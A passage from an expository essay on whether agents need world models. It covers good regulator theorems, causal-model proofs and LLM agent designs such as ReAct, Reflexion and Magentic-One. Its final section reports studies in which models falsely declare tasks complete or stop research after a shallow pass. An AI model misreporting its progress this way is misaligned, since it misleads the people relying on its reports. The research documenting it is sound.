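- The match can be empty. If the house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees whatever happens, a regulator that never does anything is as good as any other and counts as a model of the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, raise this objection and cite the researcher John Wentworth for it.
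- The match contains no predictions. It pairs cold weather with heating, but nothing in it indicates how cold the house would get without heating. It is a policy.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), one of these premises is that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

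*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, 2025) offers a repair of the original good regulator theorem. It proves that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, even with limited senses, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and it is the observer who ascribes them. The result therefore supports the intentional stance more than the view that agents need a world model to plan.

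Control engineers have a related result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in the mid-1970s. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) discusses it alongside Conant and Ashby's theorem. According to the principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of whatever generates them. In the cruise control with speed *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*, a throttle set in proportion to the error always left a small error on a hill. If the throttle instead keeps opening while the car is too slow and keeps closing while it is too fast, it can come to rest only when the error is zero. A car set to 65 then goes exactly 65 on a 1% slope, with the throttle at 7 degrees. With no error to change it, the accumulated throttle setting stays constant, as the slope does, and in this sense it is a copy of the slope.

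If the road gets steadily steeper, the car lags again, because the controller contains no model of a steady increase. The theorem proves that a model is necessary, but the required model is tiny. It represents only how the slope changes over time, not roads, engines or destinations.

### Adapting to many changes

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, set a more demanding standard for success. The agent must keep its regret low after any of a large set of changes to its surroundings, when it learns what has changed but has no chance to practise. Regret is the gap between the value an agent can expect from its decision and the value of the best decision available. They conclude that to meet this standard, an agent must know a causal model, a record of which variables affect which others and how strongly.

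They illustrate the proof with a doctor who decides whether to give a painkiller to patients who may have either or both of two diseases that nobody can observe directly. In a simplified version, the painkiller is worth +1 to a patient with disease *Y* and −1 to a patient without it. Suppose someone can switch either disease on or off in any patient and tells the doctor when they do.

1. Someone switches disease *X* off in everybody. If 20% of the patients still have *Y*, the painkiller is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so a good doctor withholds it.
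2. Someone switches *Y* on in everybody. The painkiller is now worth +1, so the doctor gives it.
3. A share *q* of the patients gets the change in step 1 and the rest get the change in step 2. The doctor knows *q* but can't tell the patients apart. The painkiller is worth −0.6*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 1.6*q* on average, so the doctor stops giving it when *q* passes 0.625.
4. An observer who knows what the painkiller is worth, but knows nothing about the diseases, watches for this switch and works backwards from 0.625 to the 20%.
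5. The observer repeats the procedure with *X* switched on in step 1. If 40% of the patients then have *Y*, the doctor switches at about 0.833. The two switching points differ, so *X* affects *Y*.

The doctor decided only about painkillers, but we can infer from those decisions how one hidden disease affects another. A record of who has which disease would not be enough to infer this, because a correlation between *X* and *Y* is consistent with either one causing the other.

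Richens and Everitt prove that this works in almost all environments of the kind they consider. If the agent always decides optimally, the observer recovers the causal model exactly. If the agent has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

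A test of the procedure used 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision fell within its permitted regret. When that regret was 30% of the original difference in value between the two decisions, the procedure found the correct causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The theorem has two main restrictions. First, the agent must cope with every mixture of changes to every relevant variable, which is far more than any real agent faces. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes would still reveal part of the model. Second, the agent's decisions must not influence the environment. This condition suits a program that classifies images, but it excludes thermostats, robots and most reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases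 but have not proved it.

The ban on practice matters because an agent that can safely try bad settings, as Ashby's homeostat can, may recover without a causal model.

### Reaching many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem for agents that do act on their surroundings. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. By a world model they mean an approximate list of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action, taken in each state, leads to each other state. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

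- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the full state of the environment.
- The agent has a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, with no randomness.
- The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the depth, *n*.
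- For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent would. If *δ* = 0.1, it does at least 90% as well.

There is no assumption about how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

A door with two states, open and shut, can illustrate the proof. Pulling an open door always shuts it, and pushing a shut door opens it 75% of the time. An experimenter wants to find that 75% figure but can see only the agent's policy. She gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can start with a push and then succeed at most *k* times in ten attempts to push the shut door open, or it can start with a pull and then succeed more than *k* times in ten attempts. The first move doesn't count as an attempt and only shows which option the agent has chosen.

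| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22% | 78% | Pull |
| 7 | 47% | 53% | Pull |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Push |
| 9 | 94% | 6% | Push |

An optimal agent switches from pull to push at *k* = 8. Without having to watch the door, the experimenter estimates (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75, which is exactly right here and would generally be within about a tenth. An agent only 80% as good as the best might switch at *k* = 7, where the two chances are nearly equal, and she would then estimate 0.65. It could not switch at 6, because 22% is much less than 80% of 78%. Repeating this for each state, action and result gives the whole model.

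More attempts give a finer estimate, and each attempt adds two subgoals. If the true probability is *p*, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For *p* = 0.75 the limits are as follows.

| Depth of goals | *δ* = 0.1 | *δ* = 0.5 | *δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

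An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must therefore still contain accurate probabilities if it can manage goals of depth 1,001. The exception is rare events, about which the agent may contain almost no information, because an error of 0.02 is small next to a probability of 0.75 but larger than a probability of 0.01.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of data, from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and gave them goals with depth settings from 10 to 600.

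| Depth setting | Average error, 500 training steps | Average error, 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the procedure still worked because the agents did well on average. The errors stop falling at a depth of about 200, presumably because the experimenter can't extract knowledge that the agent never acquired.

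These agents were built with a world model. Each one learned transition probabilities from its random steps and used them to calculate its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour alone. It is not evidence that agents built without a model end up with one, a claim supported only by the theorem.

### Is the theorem's agent just answering a quiz?

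The door goals look odd because they are almost questions about how often the door opens. An agent that picks correctly between "at most 7" and "more than 7" has in effect reported whether the door opens about three times in four. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes this point about the original proof, whose core goals depend only on telling which of two events is more likely when moving at random, not on moving intelligently around the world. A defender of Brooks could reply that no animal needs to make such choices correctly, and that assuming an agent can always do so comes close to assuming that it knows the probabilities.

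I think this is a strong objection to the proof but a weaker one to the conclusion, because real tasks contain choices of the same form. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer. If it would find an engineer 60% of the time and it chooses the repair, an observer learns that the repair probably works at least about 60% of the time. Each such choice reveals only one inequality, so a robot with a few familiar choices can manage with very rough information. It needs more precise information as the choices multiply and their odds get closer.

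The same 2026 paper extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part. Its version also needs far fewer goals. Partial observation matters for replanning pipelines, which see only the files and messages they open. But if every state looks the same to the agent and its goals concern only what it sees, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities.

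### What is left of the case against models

In the door example, Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model holds only if the agent can try again. Looking at the door tells an agent whether it is open now, but not how often a push will open it. The agent doesn't need to know that if it can push, look and push again, but it does if it must commit itself before the first push. Sensing can replace prediction when mistakes have minor consequences and can be undone, as in Kirsh's jigsaw puzzle.

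The theorem also does not apply to agents with a single goal. A thermostat's policy shows that its designer expected the furnace to warm the room, but not by how much.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain any information about the size of the transition probabilities, even if it always acts optimally. If pulling never opens a shut door, the best way to open it on the next move is to push, whether pushing works 75% of the time or 5%. The agent can choose correctly every time by knowing only which action is more likely to work.

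The largest gap is that the theorem does not prove that the agent plans with a model, only that one exists in the policy, as Richens and colleagues state. Suppose someone writes the best opening moves for the door goals on a card: pull for *k* up to 7, push for *k* of 8 or more. An experimenter can extract 0.75 from the card as easily as from a planner, but the card calculates nothing. Whoever wrote it had to know the odds or discover them by trial and error.

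Brooks could therefore be right that a capable robot needs no separate part for making predictions, but wrong if he meant that its responses could contain no information about how the world works. A policy trained without an explicit model, which engineers call model-free training, may still contain an implicit one.

### What people mean by "world model"

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the term's meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. He separates three uses of knowledge about the world: planning at the moment of decision, practising on simulated experience, and acting directly through a learned policy. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is stricter, requiring an internal model of the world's hidden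 state and of how actions change it, which the agent can use to imagine what could happen next.

| Sense of "model" | What a system needs | Does a simple thermostat have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A response that depends only on the state of what it regulates | Yes |
| Virgo and colleagues | States that an observer can interpret as beliefs | Yes, possibly a trivial one |
| Richens and colleagues | A policy from which an observer can extract transition probabilities | No |
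| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | An internal model that supports imagining and comparing futures | No |

The card with the opening moves has a model of the door in the sense used by Richens and colleagues, but not in the strictest sense. On Godfrey-Smith's reading, Dennett's Popperian creatures need a model in the strictest sense, because they have to assess what would happen if they acted.

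### Evidence that could settle a particular case

An experimenter can test a system that accepts goals for an implicit world model by giving it either-or goals, finding where its choices switch, and comparing the odds implied by those switches with what really happens. This requires no access to the system's internals, so it would also work on a commercial product. The goals should be new to the system, since training on the same goals could have taught it the right answers one by one. A bad result is harder to interpret than a good one because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may have learned how its environment works and still plan badly. In that case, a search of its internal activity might find knowledge that its choices don't reveal.

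A researcher can find out whether a system uses its model only by changing the model and watching the behaviour. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 case in which researchers trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When the researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training, so the network was evidently using the record. But the record described the current board, and a system could use such a record without predicting the effects of its own moves.

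Changing the world can serve the same purpose. Suppose someone oils the door so that pushing opens it 95% of the time, and lets an agent watch a few hundred pushes without setting it any goals. The best opening moves for *k* = 8 and *k* = 9 change from push to pull. An agent that calculates its moves can correct both by revising one number, while an agent that has stored them separately must relearn each by practice.

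An agent that reaches many goals may still fail such a test, because adapting to changes can take more knowledge than reaching goals. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the door opens. An agent can reach every goal that involves the door and the lamp by knowing that the two go together. If someone then disconnects the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the door switched on the lamp or the lamp's circuit opened the door.

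## ReAct, Reflexion, tree search and replanning orchestrators compared

An agent can know how the world works and still act without using that knowledge. In an AI pipeline, whether the agent uses it depends partly on the program that calls the language model. The program determines what the model reads at each call, what checks the result and what happens after a failure. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published four designs for such programs.

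### ReAct: think, act, observe

The simplest design, whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", makes the model alternate between notes to itself and actions.

1. The program gives the model a task, a list of permitted actions and a few worked examples.
2. The model writes a thought, such as a subgoal or a comment on the last result. The thought changes nothing in the world, but the model reads it at every later step.
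3. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out.
4. The program adds the result, called an observation, to the text.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with PaLM-540B, a Google model, without changing its weights. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly fewer than the same model reasoning without looking anything up (29.4%). In a sample of ReAct's wrong answers, 47% came from reasoning errors, and a common one was getting stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

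ReAct's thoughts may contribute less to its performance than the ALFWorld result suggests. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), success in such games came mainly from how closely the worked examples resembled the tasks, and small changes to the examples could make the agent fail.

### Reflexion: write down the lesson and start again

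ReAct keeps nothing when a run ends. Reflexion adds a memory of failed attempts.

1. An actor, which may itself be a ReAct loop, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be a set of tests, a fixed rule or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the record and writes a short lesson about what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The program stores the lesson, usually keeping no more than three, and resets the surroundings.
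5. The actor tries again with the lessons in front of it, until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) ended an attempt in ALFWorld if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. ReAct with plain restarts stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion solved 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

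On HotpotQA, the program gave the agent feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was correct, which few real tasks provide. But the design is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-control agent that wraps Reflexion around ReAct and remembers three lessons.

### Tree search: compare options before settling on one

ReAct and Reflexion follow one line of action at a time. Tree of Thoughts compares several partial solutions, entirely in text.

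1. A programmer decides what counts as one step of a solution, such as one line of arithmetic.
2. The model proposes several next steps from each partial solution.
3. The model rates each result, for example as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
4. A search program keeps the best few and returns to step 2. Alternatively, it follows the best one until the rating falls too low, then backs up to an earlier step.
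5. The search ends with a complete solution or at a limit on steps.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games when it wrote out a single line of reasoning, and about 60% of those attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first step. With tree search, it solved 45% when the program kept one partial solution at each step and 74% when it kept five.

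Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) searches over real actions:

1. Starting from the root of the tree, the program selects a promising position.
2. The model proposes several actions there. The program carries out each one and records the observation.
3. The model scores each new position after reading the observation.
4. The program continues from the best position until the attempt ends.
5. It uses the outcome to update the average score of every position along the path.
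6. If the attempt failed, the model writes a lesson, and the search returns to step 1.

The selection rule balances high-scoring options against rarely tried ones by picking the option with the highest *V* + *w*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *V* is the option's average score, *n* the number of visits to it, *N* the number of visits to the position before it, and *w* a weight. With *w* = 1 and *N* = 10, an option with an average of 0.6 over eight visits gets 1.14, and an option with an average of 0.4 over two visits gets 1.47, so the program tries the second option next.

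*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared the designs on HumanEval. With GPT-3.5, ReAct solved 56.9% of the problems, Reflexion 68.1% and LATS 83.8%. With GPT-4, Reflexion solved 91.0% and LATS 92.7%, so the search helped the weaker model far more. LATS also takes more compute, and it works only where the program can return to an earlier state, which is easy with text but impossible once an email has been sent.

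### Orchestrators that replan

Microsoft's Magentic-One has an orchestrator that directs four workers. One browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it.

1. The orchestrator writes a task ledger, which lists the facts it has, the facts it needs to look up or work out, and its guesses.
2. It adds a plan that assigns steps to workers.
3. Before each action it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions. Is the request satisfied? Is the team repeating itself? Is it making progress? Which worker should act next, and with what instruction?
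4. The chosen worker acts and reports back.
5. If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, a counter goes up by one. While it stands at two or less, the work continues from step 3.
6. When the counter passes two, the orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, then revises the facts and the plan. The workers clear their memory of the conversation and the work resumes.
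7. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit, and it then gives its answer or best guess.

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested Magentic-One on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and calculating. It answered 38% correctly, compared with 92% for people and about 7% for GPT-4 alone. When they replaced its orchestrator with one that only chose the next worker, without ledgers or plans, performance fell by 31%.

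They also removed workers one at a time, which amounts to a test of plasticity. Without the workers that write and run code, the team had the file reader read a program and predict its output. Without the file reader, it looked for an online viewer to open a PDF. These substitutions sometimes worked, but removing any one worker still lowered performance by at least 21%.

Newer orchestrators also keep a written record. The one in *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) stores each task's description, owner and status outside the conversation, and software checks that every pending task has an owner.

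### What feedback changes and how far each design looks

| Design | What feedback can change | How far ahead it compares options | Where it tests them | What survives to the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The next thought and action | No systematic comparison | In the environment | Nothing |
| Reflexion | The next action, then the whole next attempt | No systematic comparison | In the environment | Up to three lessons |
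| Tree of Thoughts | Nothing from outside reaches the search | Three steps in the Game of 24, five to ten in crosswords | In text | Nothing |
| LATS | Which branch the program tries next, and the lessons | To the end of an attempt | In the environment, after which the model scores the result | The tree, its scores and the lessons |
| Magentic-One | The next instruction, the facts and the plan | One plan for the whole task, without rival plans | In the environment | Facts, guesses and a revised plan |

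A system can have more of one of these properties and less of another. Tree of Thoughts looks further ahead than ReAct but is less adaptive, because it can't respond to events outside its own text. Magentic-One may write a twenty-step plan, but that doesn't mean it has compared that plan with alternatives.

### One locked door

Suppose a robot in a hall has to reach a laboratory. A short east corridor and a longer west corridor both lead there, but the laboratory door at the end of the east corridor is locked, and the robot can't tell this from the hall. After trying the locked door and getting an error, one model turns back, while another repeats the failed action until some other part of the design intervenes.

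In this invented example, a thought and its action take one model call. ReAct and Reflexion allow 30 actions per attempt. Reflexion uses the ALFWorld rule, and LATS treats a locked door as the end of a branch. The orchestrator makes two calls to write its facts and plan, then two for every move, one for the progress ledger and one for the worker. Counting stops when the robot enters the laboratory.

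| Design | Model that heeds the error | Model that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 5 calls, 1 error | 30 calls, 29 errors, never arrives |
| Reflexion | 5 calls, 1 error | 8 calls, 4 errors |
| Tree of Thoughts | 7 calls, 1 error, never arrives | The same |
| LATS | 7 calls, 1 error | 7 calls, 1 error |
| Replanning orchestrator | 12 calls, 1 error | 19 calls, 3 errors |

With the model that responds to errors, the robot under ReAct goes east, tries the door, comes back, goes west and enters. The extra machinery in the other designs adds nothing. With the model that repeats itself, the robot needs that machinery to arrive. Reflexion stops the first attempt at the fourth identical failure, uses one call to write a lesson and needs two more to take the west route. The orchestrator's counter reaches three after the third failure, which triggers a new plan that sends the robot west.

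Fourney and colleagues suspected a similar overhead in Magentic-One, which compared better with its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Tree of Thoughts fails because the model rates the shorter route higher and cannot discover the lock. If a notice in the hall mentioned the lock, the search could choose the west corridor and make no errors. The Game of 24 suits Tree of Thoughts because the four numbers are all the information the model needs.

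LATS gets the same result with both models, because the search program abandons the failed branch whatever the model would have done. However, the program has to return the robot to an earlier position three times. A simulation can simply reset the robot's position, but in a building the robot has to walk back each time.

### The designs on Dennett's tower

ReAct is closest to the Skinnerian level of Dennett's tower because it tests actions by taking them, although it can reject a bad action in its reasoning first. Reflexion also learns from real failures, but it stores what it learns in words, a Gregorian tool. Magentic-One similarly combines trying actions in the world with keeping a written record.

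Tree of Thoughts is the clearest Popperian design, even by Godfrey-Smith's strict standard. The model predicts what would follow from a step and drops that step if the result looks hopeless.

LATS seems to belong on the same floor, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it needs no world model, because it carries out each action and observes the result. Its floor therefore depends on the environment. When it runs code on a scratch copy, its trials are harmless. If it acted directly on a company's live database, it would be Skinnerian, and its errors could be expensive.

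All four designs also use a model that learned from human writing, so in one sense they are Gregorian from the start. The tower distinguishes the programs around the model better than it distinguishes the complete systems.

### Replanning and Ashby's second loop

Magentic-One's two loops closely resemble those of the homeostat. The outer loop does nothing until the stall counter passes two, as the homeostat's switches did not move until a magnet passed its limit. A designer chose the limit in each system, and both systems keep the first arrangement that works.

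The main difference is how the next trial is chosen. Ashby took his settings from a table of random numbers, whereas a planner uses the record of the failure. Suppose a test fails and any one of 100 settings could be at fault. Guessing at random, with repeats allowed, takes 100 tries on average. Working through the list without repeats takes about 50. If the error message narrows the list to four, checking those in turn takes two or three on average.

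A model that misreads a failure may keep proposing variations on the same bad plan, while random settings eventually cover every possibility. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Zhou and colleagues found that Reflexion's lessons were often too generic to help, and the agent tended to get stuck. With Reflexion, the agent bought a fully suitable product in 35% of cases, compared with 32% when ReAct simply retried.

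The homeostat's trigger was mechanical, whereas Magentic-One's counter depends on a model's judgement of whether the team is making progress. If the model wrongly judges that it is, the second loop may not start.

Replanning also leaves the model's weights and the program's rules unchanged. Whether the system as a whole has changed its rules depends on whether an observer counts the ledger as one of its rules, as with Ashby's switches.

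### Search moves inside the model

The programs of 2023 partly made up for models' inability to recover from a bad start. Developers have since trained models to do some of this work themselves by rewarding correct answers after long written reasoning. In a single stretch of text, such a model can propose a step, check it, abandon it and try another.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces several routes to this. One was Searchformer, a network trained on records of a classical search algorithm solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and then trained to find solutions in fewer search steps. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) trained models to backtrack and to judge their own partial solutions, tasks that Tree of Thoughts had split between a search program and separate model calls. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) went further by training a model to look several steps ahead in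 its hidden states, the numbers it computes between reading and writing, without writing those steps down. This improved its results on puzzles such as Sudoku.

Models can also learn to use tools through training. In an early example, Yao and colleagues trained smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, did better on HotpotQA than a 62-billion-parameter model that was only prompted.

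It remains unclear how much new ability such training creates. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) calls the mechanism poorly understood and notes that untrained base models can match or outperform the trained ones when given several attempts. The training may therefore mainly help a model reach on its first try answers it could already reach in several. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) also reports that some models gain much less than others.

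A model that searches internally can do without the outer program of Tree of Thoughts, but it still needs the observations in ReAct, because it can't find out by reasoning alone whether, for example, a door is locked.

### How far ahead models plan

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that newer language models can plan, contrary to several earlier studies of language models. They generated 360 tasks in eight areas, such as stacking blocks and delivering goods, gave the models no tools, and used a separate program to check every plan. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner (a program that searches a formal description of the task).

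| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the areas despite the random names, so similar puzzles in its training may have helped it. But in the four areas it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before.

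Some of the models' plans ran to more than 200 steps, but a long plan doesn't always require long lookahead. In the block-stacking tasks, the model often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks from there, a safe method that doesn't require comparing alternatives. In Sokoban, by contrast, a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The models also used far more computing power than the classical planners, which typically finish within seconds on one processor core.

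Other tests suggest that the need for outside help varies by model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks in an easier benchmark with or without a pipeline that uses a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone, but with the pipeline it solved every task in three of the four sets.

Research on hidden states suggests more limited lookahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict a model's coming words from its hidden states. The top five guesses included the correct word fragment more than half the time for the next two fragments, but accuracy declined after that. On most tasks, the paper found no sign of a precise overall plan early in the reasoning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights and found that some settle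 on a word such as "accountant" early enough to write "an" before it. This ability grew with model size, but even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhymes.

These findings are compatible with plans of 200 steps, because a model that foresees little at any one moment can still plan far ahead by writing down partial results and rereading them, as people do on paper. The studies of hidden states also covered different and often smaller models.

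Evidence of a hidden plan needs the same care as evidence of a world model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information about later words that researchers can detect in a model from information that the model uses, which they test by altering it and checking whether the output changes. Using the easier standard, detection, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models keep information about correct continuations they did not choose. This could help a model switch to another continuation, but it doesn't show that the model compared them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) lists clearer cases in games, including a chess network that represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns.

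### Recovering from failure

Making a plan and repairing one are different abilities. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 400 tasks that required several tools, and made some of the tools fail. Some faults were visible, such as an error code, and others were hidden, such as a negative stock count. Some cleared after one call and others were permanent. To recover, a model had to retry, find another route or, where there was none, give up.

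| | Fault passes | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible fault | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden fault | 28% | 18% |

These are average recovery rates with a prompt that warned the models that tools might fail. When a visible fault cleared after one call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 49% of the tasks without the warning and 75.5% with it, close to the 77% it completed when nothing failed.

The low rates in the second row matter most for replanning, because a pipeline can't start its second loop if it accepts a false result as good. In the corridor example, the equivalent would be a door marked "Laboratory" that opened into a storeroom, with no error to trigger replanning.

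Zhu and colleagues also compared six models with published weights. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. Six models from different developers are a small sample for inferring a trend, but the gap suggests that recovery may need separate training.

Recovery also depends on how an error reaches the model. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion weights repeated a call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time, although repeating it was the right response, and one of the five never did. Retrying isn't always safe, because a payment that timed out may have gone through, and a second attempt could pay twice.

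The opposite mistake is common in very small models. Woo and colleagues cite a test in which leaving a failed call in the conversation raised the chance of repeating it from 6% to 54%. A description of the failure removed most of this effect, while a clean restart that dropped the failed attempt led to the most repetition. This supports the restarts in Reflexion and Magentic-One, which clear the old conversation but carry a written lesson forward.

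Woo and colleagues kept the failed call in the model's context and added a message describing the error and advising whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On visible errors in Zhu and colleagues' tasks, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second set of 24 tasks, which included silently corrupted results.

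## Stopping when done or improving without end

An agent that recovers from every error still has to stop at some point, and when it should stop depends on the kind of goal it has. Let *s* be the state of a system and its surroundings, *G* the set of states that satisfy the goal, and *f* a function that scores results.

| Goal | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attain a state | Act until *s* is in *G*, then stop | A chess program trying to checkmate its opponent |
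| Hold a state | Keep *s* in *G* at all times | A thermostat |
| Improve a score | Whenever a new result *x* has *f*(*x*) > *f*(*b*), replace the best result so far, *b*, with *x* | An AI research loop looking for better programs |

The evidence needed to show that a goal has been met depends on the kind of goal. One checkmate proves that a chess program has reached its goal. A thermostat has to keep holding its setpoint, so one cold morning can prove that it has failed, but past success can't prove that it will never fail. When the goal is to improve a score, an observer can say only that one result is better than another, unless she knows the highest possible score. If she does, the goal becomes one of attainment. For example, a pipeline that tries to raise the number of passing tests in a set of twelve is finished when all twelve pass.

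One kind of goal can also contain another. The chess program's goal is to attain a win, but while it considers a move, it keeps improving its choice until its time for that move runs out. The thermostat holds the room's temperature all winter by attaining 20.5 degrees over and over.

### How an AI agent decides that it has finished

An agent's run can end when a check passes, the model declares the task finished, or a budget runs out. *AgentDisCo* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly revises a research agent and stops when the average score for search coverage reaches 9, after five rounds in a row without a new best, or after 20 rounds. The five-round rule is a guess that the score won't improve further. If each round had a one-in-five chance of improving the score, five failures in a row would happen about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

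Many agent frameworks end a run when the model signals that it is finished, either by calling a tool named "done" or by replying without requesting another tool. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a simulated customer-support task that required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The model measured 27.5, called "done", and the run ended.

To find out how common such mistakes are, they asked models to end each message to a simulated telephone customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached. They compared the tags with the actual state of the simulation. These are the percentages of correct tags for four of the models:

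| Model | Before acting | Partway through | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4 | 5.8–11.5 | 87.3–88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both wrapped their tags in extra code, and their figures don't count this formatting mistake as an error. Under strict scoring, GPT-6 Astra got none right.

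GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 kept track of the work but often reported it as unfinished when it was done. All three erred mostly before the customer had said that the problem was solved, so they may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer agreed. That would be a sensible reading, and the instructions would then be partly at fault.

The opposite error, claiming completion too early, is easy to provoke. In a separate set of scripted tasks, Wang and Wu's team took away a tool that the model still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of replies that falsely claimed completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The model had arguably finished its own share of the work while the task remained incomplete, a risk for any pipeline that divides work among several models. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which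 mattered more.

Research agents also stop early when nobody interferes. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tended to settle on the first explanation it could defend and write its report after one shallow pass. A program outside the agent rejected one such report and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The agent still concluded that the original method was best, but with better support.

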